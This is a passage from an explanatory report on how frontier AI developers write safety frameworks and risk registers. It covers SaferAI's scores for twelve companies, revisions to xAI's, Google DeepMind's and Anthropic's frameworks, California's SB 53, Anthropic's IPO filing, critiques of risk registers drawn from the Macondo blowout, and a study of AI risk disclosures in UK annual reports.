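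Numerical indicators are also rare. Eight companies score 10% or less for putting numbers on their capability thresholds, and many use phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without defining them. Nine score 10% or less for tracking changes outside the company, such as attackers becoming more skilled. Those changes can matter as much as a new model. If serious attempts to misuse Larkfield's model rose from two to four a year, the highest acceptable failure rate for its safeguards would fall from 1% to 0.5%, even if the model stayed the same.

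No company scores above 10% for setting numerical thresholds for its safeguards against misuse. The researchers were looking for rules such as allowing fewer than 1% of attempts to bypass the safeguards to succeed, the figure Larkfield derived from its tolerance. Companies are more specific about protecting models from theft. Google DeepMind, for example, refers to numbered security levels from the research organisation RAND.

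Outsiders would need the tolerance, the capability threshold and the safeguard threshold to repeat Larkfield's calculation for a real company. Without these, outsiders can't tell whether the company's safeguards are strong enough even by its own standards.

The frameworks are weakest on unknown risks. Eight companies score 0% for committing to look for them, and the other four score 10%. OpenAI's first framework did better and included a dedicated team effort to find new kinds of risk and a warning that its list of risks was "almost certainly not exhaustive". The median score for measures against losing control of a model is 6%, mainly because companies describe research they hope to do instead of safeguards they will use.

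Few companies describe anyone independent enough to challenge decisions. Nine of the twelve score 0% for having an executive risk officer. Anthropic scores 75% for its Responsible Scaling Officer, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the officer's role is to make decisions or to challenge them. Seven companies score 0% on internal audit, and the highest score is Microsoft's 50%. All twelve score 0% for promising to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference.

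### How far to trust the scores

The study rates documents, and a company's practice can differ from what it writes. xAI promised in its framework to share test results, then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. A careful company that writes little would score worse than it deserves. The researchers also checked whether a framework contained a threshold without judging whether the threshold was adequate, so a company could earn points for a limit so high that no model would ever reach it.

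Companies with less capable models may also find it easier to make ambitious promises, because they are less likely to have to keep them soon. Companies other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta have the highest scores on 24 of the 65 criteria. Naver, for example, gets 90% for promising to test its models every three months or whenever their performance increases sixfold.

One team chose both the criteria and the weights. It based the criteria on the framework by Campos and colleagues, and several people worked on both, so companies that share SaferAI's approach to risk have an advantage. Which company ranks first depends on the weights. If analysing risks counted for 40% of the total and the other groups of criteria for 20% each, OpenAI would beat Anthropic by 32.2% to 31.6%. The low scores across the industry depend much less on the weights, since no company reaches 50%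 in any group.

SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, which came third. The researchers disclose this and publish their reasons for every score, so readers can check for favouritism. Removing G42 would leave the median at 18% but lower the 51% figure, because G42 has the top score for outside audits and for its management risk committee.

Meta scores one point higher than Google DeepMind in SaferAI's study, but two other assessments put Google DeepMind ahead. AI Lab Watch, a scorecard of AI companies' safety practices, gives Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index for winter 2025, which uses 33 indicators, also ranks Google DeepMind higher. Both give credit for safety research and model cards, while SaferAI counts only the companies' frameworks. Meta's framework describes its threat scenarios in more detail, and Google DeepMind's leaves the company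 more discretion.

SaferAI's ranking is more useful for holding a company to its commitments, while the broader rankings are better for comparing how much safety work companies do.

### Changes between versions

xAI and Google DeepMind both revised their frameworks during the study. In February 2025, xAI planned to have outside experts test its safeguards. By August, it said only that it "may" give them unredacted versions of its publications. It had also promised to notify law enforcement immediately in some cases, and this too became something it "may" do. An earlier draft had included specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, which xAI released in July, exceeded the draft's thresholds for hacking ability, and the final version a month later had no such thresholds.

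Google DeepMind used to define one of its thresholds as AI research speeding up substantially, for example to twice its 2020–2024 pace. It now compares the pace with "historical rates" and gives no number. Outsiders could have compared the pace of research with the old figure, but under the new wording they have to rely on the company's judgement. The company also added a provision that lets it consider how much risk its model adds to what competitors' models already pose.

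Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for either company's changes. They acknowledge that a company may simplify a document while improving its internal practices, but without an explanation, readers can't tell whether the company has learned something or lowered its standards.

Anthropic explained its February 2026 rewrite of its framework. The study's 34% score for Anthropic is for the version before that rewrite, not the current one. The table compares the study's findings with version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026.

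| Finding about the old version | Version 3.4 | Does the finding still hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Commits to pausing training if safeguards fall short (50%) | Requires a delay only in certain situations that depend on competitors | No |
| Sets test dates by both time and computing power (100%) | Requires a risk report every three to six months, plus an analysis of any significantly more capable release | No |
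| Doesn't promise outside evaluators freedom to publish (0%) | Lets reviewers publish criticism but not confidential information | Mostly not |
| Gives no tolerance as a probability and a severity | Still gives none | Yes |
| Doesn't specify an internal audit function (25%) | Promises regular internal reviews without saying who does them | Yes |
| Gives its risk officer an unclear role (75%) | Has the officer approve model decisions and also oversee the policy | Yes |

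The study also found that numerical thresholds are rare in general, but this is less true of Anthropic now, since its threshold for automated research uses a doubling of the pace of progress. The company would probably lose points on pausing and gain some on outside review, but someone would have to rescore the framework to know its new total.

Anthropic has also changed how it decides whether a risk is acceptable. It used to promise to keep risk below an acceptable level, but now it explains whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. If Larkfield capped the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 10,000, it would have to reject a model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing one, however useful the model was. Weighing benefits against risks, it could release that model if it expected large enough gains in medicine. This approach may be a more honest account of how companies decide, but outsiders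 would find a breach much harder to prove.

### What SB 53 adds

According to Stelling and colleagues, California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own framework, though it is unclear what would count as a violation. The law could encourage developers to write vague commitments, because it is hard to prove that a company failed to "consider" a pause.

Companies may use documents separate from their main policies to meet the law. Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, which the researchers did not score because they found the main policy more comprehensive. The documents can also differ in scope. Anthropic uses "catastrophic" in its main policy for harms such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, and it deals with SB 53's definition elsewhere. An attack that killed 100 people would exceed the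 law's threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries but might not count as catastrophic under the main policy, so anyone checking the company's promises needs to read both documents.

### Companies with older risk departments

Anthropic and OpenAI score higher on governance than Microsoft, Amazon and Google DeepMind, even though Microsoft, Amazon and Google are much older companies and had corporate risk and audit functions long before they built generative AI. Anthropic scores 49% and OpenAI 35%, while Microsoft scores 24%, Amazon 22% and Google DeepMind 11%. The median is 20%.

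Each of the older companies is strongest where it could reuse something it already had. Microsoft gives named senior executives authority over risks and subjects its framework to its existing internal audit. It also has the highest score for explaining its governance to outsiders. Amazon, which runs a large cloud computing business, devotes nearly three pages to protecting its models from theft and scores 74% on this, the highest of any company. Google DeepMind describes its framework as a complement to Google's existing safety practices, but gives little detail about who makes decisions.

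This experience has not led to a measurable tolerance for catastrophic AI risk. Microsoft also scores 7% and Amazon 11% for identifying risks, both well below Anthropic and OpenAI.

The study probably underrates these companies' governance, because it scores only what is in their frameworks. Amazon, for instance, scored 0% for internal audit because its framework doesn't mention auditors. A company of Amazon's size almost certainly employs some, but outsiders can't tell whether they examine dangerous AI capabilities as well as accounts and warehouses. Larkfield could avoid this doubt by stating in its framework which AI controls its auditors test and how often.

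### Evidence from filings and job advertisements

Anthropic filed its IPO prospectus on 26 October 2026. Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* reports that the prospectus has more than 90 pages of risk disclosures. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the disclosures contain little about the risks to people other than investors.

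Those pages are a poor substitute for a risk register. They are meant to warn investors, and US rules don't require a company to rate each risk, name its owner or set a threshold for action. A company could write a long and accurate warning about biological misuse without testing any safeguards.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) shows who appoints the people who oversee risk. Its cover states that the Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect a majority of the board, while a company owned by the founders holds 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. This description doesn't include how staff rate a risk or which indicator reading would stop a release.

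Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, thinks the filing makes clear who can pause a release, and urges investors to test whether that authority would survive a missed revenue target. OpenAI's history gives some reason to doubt that it would. Stokel-Walker (2026) recounts in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI* that OpenAI's board dismissed chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023. Altman returned four days later, after a staff revolt and heavy pressure from investors, and most of the directors behind the dismissal left. This shows that a board can have the formal power to act and still be unable to enforce its decision, although the dispute was not over a risk indicator or limit. Anthropic's leaders did pause general releases eleven days after the company's shares began trading, but nobody imposed that decision on them.

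Job advertisements and announced plans are weaker evidence than a filing. If Larkfield advertised for a head of enterprise risk, the advertisement would show that it wanted to fill the post, but not whether it did or whether the person hired could delay a launch. In October 2024, Anthropic said it planned to set up an Executive Risk Council to oversee its security programmes. Its July 2026 framework doesn't mention the council, so readers can't tell from it whether the council exists or what it has decided.

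## Do risk registers reduce risk or only document it?

A frontier AI developer could keep a complete, up-to-date risk register and be no safer for it. Critics mainly claim that registers protect the people who write them, create an illusion of control, split connected risks into separate rows, and have vague entries because of fear of lawsuits.

There is little direct evidence on whether risk registers reduce risk. *The use of risk registers by project managers*, a study of ten managers in the UK, notes that there is little earlier research on what managers do with their registers. Themsen, who followed two large Danish public investment programmes, writes that little is known about the long-term effects of risk management in general.

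### Protecting the people who write the register

Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, is the best-known critic. In *The Risk Management of Everything*, Power (2004) separates primary risk, such as a company's accounts being badly wrong, from secondary risk, such as the auditor losing money or reputation for having approved them. Power argues that professions, companies and governments put more and more of their effort into the secondary kind. In one of Power's examples, university staff who worry about blame write such bland references that employers stop relying on them and hire consultants to check applicants instead.

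A register can encourage the same behaviour. A Larkfield manager who was afraid of missing something might add 60 minor risks so that nobody could later say the company had overlooked them. If each took 20 minutes to review every quarter, the reviews would take 80 hours a year, or two working weeks that a specialist could have spent attacking the biological screening. Power thinks this self-protection is rational for each individual, which makes it hard to stop.

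*The risk management of nothing* (Power, 2009), written after the financial crisis, argues that enterprise risk management follows the "logic of the audit trail", in which staff concentrate on what they can document for an inspector. It concludes that the security this provides is limited at best and illusory at worst.

The argument is plausible, but Power did not measure how common the problem is. The 2004 lecture began with a look through 20 years of two accountancy magazines, and Power describes the resulting observations as "impressionistic". Vine (2020), a case study of Heathrow's Terminal 2, also warns that audit trails can lead to blame avoidance. But Arena and colleagues (2010) point out that enterprise risk management can differ between organisations and within one organisation over time. In the later essay *Artefacts of risk management*, Power writes that staff sometimes resist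 the pressure to make everything auditable and sometimes give in to it. The problem therefore seems to be a common temptation rather than something registers always cause.

An audit trail can also help auditors catch unjustified changes by the people who maintain the register. Ziosi and colleagues want registers to keep a history of changes for this kind of tracing. Suppose Larkfield cuts its rating for biological misuse from 10 to 5 a week before a launch. An auditor could miss the cut if the register holds only the latest rating, but if it keeps every version, with a date, a name and a reason, the auditor can ask what new evidence arrived that week. The auditor can also check an entry stating that screening covers every customer against the screening log. This works only if the auditor is independent and looks at the history, because a manager can always write down a plausible excuse.

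### An illusion of control

Drummond (2011) argues in *MIS and Illusions of Control* that managers can mistake the register for the situation it describes. A row rated green is a small part of a complicated problem, but it is the part senior managers see. One of Drummond's examples is Toyota, which listed damage to its reputation from faults in its Prius cars in its register but failed to act.

Budzier (2011), in *The Risk of Risk Registers*, similarly warns against mistaking the register for the risks themselves, but thinks a register can help get people from different departments to discuss risks. Liu (2011), in *Mirage Or Implementation Pitfalls*, defends registers and blames poor implementation for their problems. All of this is argument, with no measurement of whether registers reduce risk. The Journal of Information Technology (2011) published Drummond's article in its debates section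 and Budzier's as a commentary.

Drummond's argument goes back to *The Politics of Risk* (1996), a case study of Taurus, a failed £80 million computer project for the London Stock Exchange. Drummond concluded that the balance of power between decision makers ultimately determined which risks they accepted, and that risk analysis may worsen such projects by making people feel in control. If that is right, a more detailed register would not have saved Taurus, because the people who saw the risks could not stop the project.

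Some research suggests that managers neglect risks they have already identified. *Bridging the risk gap*, from Cranfield University, examined the key risks behind critical events and found that managers ignored an average of 18% of those still under consideration at the assessment stage, often because the risks were hard to measure. An AI developer could easily make this mistake with misalignment, which is much harder to measure than server outages.

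*Risk Register on IT Projects in the Banking Sector* examined 8,794 software projects at a large Brazilian bank and found that those with more registered risks ran later. This doesn't mean that registers cause delays, because difficult projects probably have more risks to record, and late projects have more time to record them. If every project logged two risks a month, a year-long project would log 24 and a six-month project would log 12, even if they were equally risky.

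The risk register for the Macondo oil well in the Gulf of Mexico did not prevent the blowout that killed 11 workers on 20 April 2010. BP's engineers had listed 23 risks while planning the well, according to the US offshore regulator BOEMRE's *Report Regarding the Causes of the April 20, 2010 Macondo Well Blowout* (2011). They classed losing control of the well as a risk to cost, and the others as risks to cost, production or schedule. They classed none as a risk to health and safety.

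The regulator found that the team had not used the register to analyse any risk since June 2009, ten months before the blowout. The leader of BP's wells team testified that staff had used a register throughout drilling. But the chief counsel of the presidential inquiry, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, found no indication that they used it once drilling began. Almost all the decisions that the chief counsel thought might have contributed to the blowout were made after that.

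The same team tracked about 10,000 cost items daily, down to $15 for a cargo box, so it could keep a detailed record up to date when managers cared about the contents. Macondo is therefore better evidence that a neglected register is useless than that registers make people overconfident, since nobody has shown that having a register made the crew feel safer.

One practical argument for a register is that it preserves knowledge when staff leave. If a quarter of Larkfield's safety staff left each year, about 56% of the original team would remain after two years (0.75²). Without a written record, those who left might take with them the reason the company distrusted a particular filter. The Small Business Administration had this problem with its missing AI inventories.

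### Separate rows for connected risks

Suppose Larkfield's register has one row for failures of the biological screening and another for failures of the activity log, and each fails on 5% of days. If the failures are independent, both happen together on 0.25% of days, or about one day a year. But a single wrong setting can turn off both, as one did at Anthropic. If that causes all the failures at Larkfield, both happen together on 5% of days, or about 18 days a year. The two rows would look the same in either case.

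This weakness is awkward for enterprise risk management, whose supporters say it helps organisations deal with risks as a whole instead of in silos (Eight to Late, 2012, summarising Power's work). Power argues that in practice the approach has preserved the boundaries between departments and neglected how risks connect.

At Macondo, the engineers had lost drilling fluid into the surrounding rock and wanted to avoid losing more. They designed a cement job that reduced the risk of further losses but raised the risk that the cement would fail to seal the well. They judged the job mainly by whether they had lost any fluid and, since they hadn't, sent home the contractors who were there to test the cement. The National Commission's chief counsel concluded that, without rigorous risk assessment, the team had solved problems in isolation and not considered their combined effect.

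Changes to the plan also combined in ways nobody had checked. The US Chemical Safety Board's *Macondo Investigation Report Volume 3* (2016) describes how the team decided to use foamed cement and then made it from cement left over from another well. The leftover cement contained an additive that prevents foam. Neither the crew nor management evaluated converting it to foamed cement. BP had a formal process for assessing changes, but it covered departures from the approved well plan and not the procedures for drilling and closing the well.

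These failures had more to do with how people made decisions than with the register's layout. Macondo is also a single case, which investigators studied because it went badly wrong. Still, the layout may not help. Kok (2026), a thesis on Dutch public construction projects, reports that registers are not always written consistently and often don't state which response addresses which cause. A manager who can't match causes to responses within one row will find it even harder to see a cause that two rows share.

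A register can also help people find connections between risks if its entries use the same names for the same things. Larkfield could list each control once and link it to every risk that relies on it. If six risks depend on the screening log, staff could find all six with one search and review them together when the log fails, which they couldn't do if six teams kept separate notes.

Power suggests looking to business continuity management, in which an organisation plans how to keep working through a disruption. Larkfield could plan what it would do if every filter stopped working for a day. The plan would be useful even if nobody had put the cause in the register.

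### Fear of lawsuits

In a US lawsuit, each side can usually demand relevant internal documents from the other. If Larkfield's register stated in January that the screening might miss contractors, and a contractor used the model in an attack in June, the victims' lawyers could use the entry to show that the company had known. A cautious lawyer might prefer a vaguer entry, such as "safeguards may not be fully effective", but an engineer who read it later would not know what to fix.

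The evidence that fear of blame keeps warnings out of risk registers is mostly indirect. At Macondo, some of the regulator's staff noticed risky features of the well's design but did not suggest changes. They told the National Commission's team that their job was to check compliance with specific rules. One added that he might be held responsible if he recommended for or against a design and it then caused problems. His explanation shows how this fear can keep a useful warning out of the record, but he was one official talking about advice, not a company employee writing in a register.

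Power predicted that auditors' reports would end up with standard, defensive wording, but doubted that liability was the main reason. In Power's view, organisations exaggerate their legal risks through their own procedures, and defensive habits have become part of how they work, so changing the law would make only a small difference.

A vague entry is also a poor legal defence. Emails and test results could still show that Larkfield knew about the gap, and a court might decide that a careful company would have found it anyway. A precise entry can help the company if staff acted on it, for example by closing contractor access within the hour and testing the repair. It does the most damage when the action it calls for is months overdue. The company's safest course is usually to fix the problems it has written down, which is also the purpose of the register.

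### AI risk in UK annual reports

*The AI Risk Observatory* (Jaworski and Sutton, 2026) provides the largest body of evidence on how specifically companies write about AI risk. It covers 9,821 annual reports published between 2020 and early 2026 by 1,362 companies listed in the UK. UK law requires these reports to describe a company's principal risks.

A program first searched the reports for terms such as "machine learning" and "chatbot", and extracted 24,189 passages with the paragraphs around them. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, then decided whether each passage described AI as a risk and graded the risk passages on three levels:

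- A boilerplate passage could appear in almost any report, such as one that calls AI a fast-changing technology that may affect the business.
- A moderate passage names an area, such as regulation, but doesn't explain how the harm would happen or what the company is doing about it.
- A substantive passage describes a specific mechanism and gives concrete controls, named systems or measurable targets. One example is a company that set aside £5 million to bring three AI systems into line with the EU's AI Act by a stated date.

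Of the 1,561 reports published in 2025, 643 (41.2%) mentioned AI as a risk, up from 2.8% in 2020. Only 67 (4.3% of all reports) discussed it substantively. Most of the other mentions were moderate rather than boilerplate, so companies usually named a real area of risk but said no more about it.

The researchers checked the model against 474 passages that a person had labelled. It found 97% of the passages about risk, but 18% of the passages it labelled as risk were not about risk. The researchers then reviewed every passage where the model and the person disagreed, but not those where they agreed, which may have favoured the model slightly. They also call the grades approximate because the line between moderate and substantive is subjective.

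The grading rule probably makes reports look vaguer than they are. Each report gets the most common grade among its risk passages, so a report with one substantive passage and two moderate ones counts as moderate. More than 4.3% of reports may therefore contain at least one substantive passage.

Readers would learn little about a company's internal register even from a perfect grade. Annual reports are written for shareholders and regulators, and companies can leave out whatever is commercially sensitive. Larkfield's register should record exactly which customers the screening might miss, but that detail doesn't belong in its annual report. Another company might publish a detailed account of its AI controls and never look at its register.

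Reporting rules and company size also seem to affect what companies write. In 2025, 57.8% of reports from London's Main Market mentioned AI risk, compared with 6.4% on AIM, a market with lighter rules and mostly smaller companies. Few reports describe actual incidents. The model tagged passages in seven of the 9,821 reports as describing harm that AI had already caused, and when the researchers read them, they found real incidents in only four. The true number of incidents was almost certainly higher.

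Jaworski and Sutton suggest four explanations for the lack of detail. Annual reports may tend to use general language, boards may not yet have the processes or data to be specific, companies may mention AI mainly to show regulators that they are aware of it, or they may fear liability and a bad reaction from investors. The study doesn't show which of these apply. A new rule may help to show this, because boards that follow the UK Corporate Governance Code must now declare whether their most important controls worked, for financial years beginning in 2026 or later. If reports soon become much more specific, companies probably already had some of the information.

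American companies show a similar pattern. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) found that the share of companies mentioning AI risk in their annual filings rose from 4% in 2020 to over 43% in 2024, but that many of these disclosures were generic. The US securities regulator has repeatedly asked for more accurate disclosures, and companies have faced legal action over misleading claims about AI. Companies can therefore face legal consequences for disclosing too little as well as for admitting too much.

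### How to tell a working register from a ritual

Outsiders can rarely see a register, but directors and internal auditors can, and they could ask four questions about the past year or two.

| Question | Good sign | Bad sign | How a ritual register could still pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did an entry change a decision or a budget? | Larkfield delays a launch to fix a gap in the register | The board "notes" the register every quarter and nothing else happens | Managers credit the register for a decision they had already made |
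| Did risks enter the register before they caused incidents? | An entry named the weak control months earlier | Staff add the risk the day after | An entry as broad as "AI safety risk" fits any incident |
| Did any ratings go up? | Ratings rise after a failed test or a new threat | Ratings only fall, often just before a launch | Managers raise the ratings of minor risks |
| Did staff finish actions on time? | Staff meet the original deadline and retest the control | Deadlines keep moving | Staff close an action by writing a policy |

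An auditor could check whether a register affects decisions by starting with the decisions instead of the register. The National Commission's chief counsel listed nine decisions at Macondo that increased risk even though a less risky alternative existed. At least seven saved time, on a rig that cost about $533,000 a day. An auditor at Larkfield could take the company's ten largest launches and spending decisions of the year and check whether anyone consulted the relevant register entry before each one. A register will often confirm what managers already planned, but if it changed none of the ten decisions, it is probably not influencing them.

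Serious incidents are rare, so it is more useful to check whether the register had named the causes of near misses and small failures. Suppose Larkfield had 20 of these in two years and its register had named the cause of 12 beforehand. The other eight would show where its staff should look harder for new risks. The 12 would need checking too, because they would point to a problem with how the company acted on risks it had already identified.

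Risk ratings should sometimes fall, since controls are meant to reduce risk. But if each change were equally likely to be a rise or a fall, the chance of ten falls in a row would be about 1 in 1,000 (0.5¹⁰). An auditor who found such a run at Larkfield should ask for the test results behind each reduction. The auditor should be just as cautious about a rating that never changes, because AI models change quickly.

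Completion rates can mislead if every action counts equally. If staff finish 18 of 20 actions on time, the rate is 90%, but the two late actions might be having outsiders run a test attack on the biological screening and fixing a gap involving contractors. Auditors should report actions on the most severe risks separately and measure delays from the original deadline, even when managers have approved a new one.

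BP's register would have failed these tests long before the blowout. For ten months, nobody had used it to analyse a risk, so nobody could have raised a rating or added a risk in response to events during drilling. A company in that position could cut its register to the ten risks its executives are prepared to spend money on, and bring it to the meetings where they decide what to launch. It should probably not add more columns to the register.
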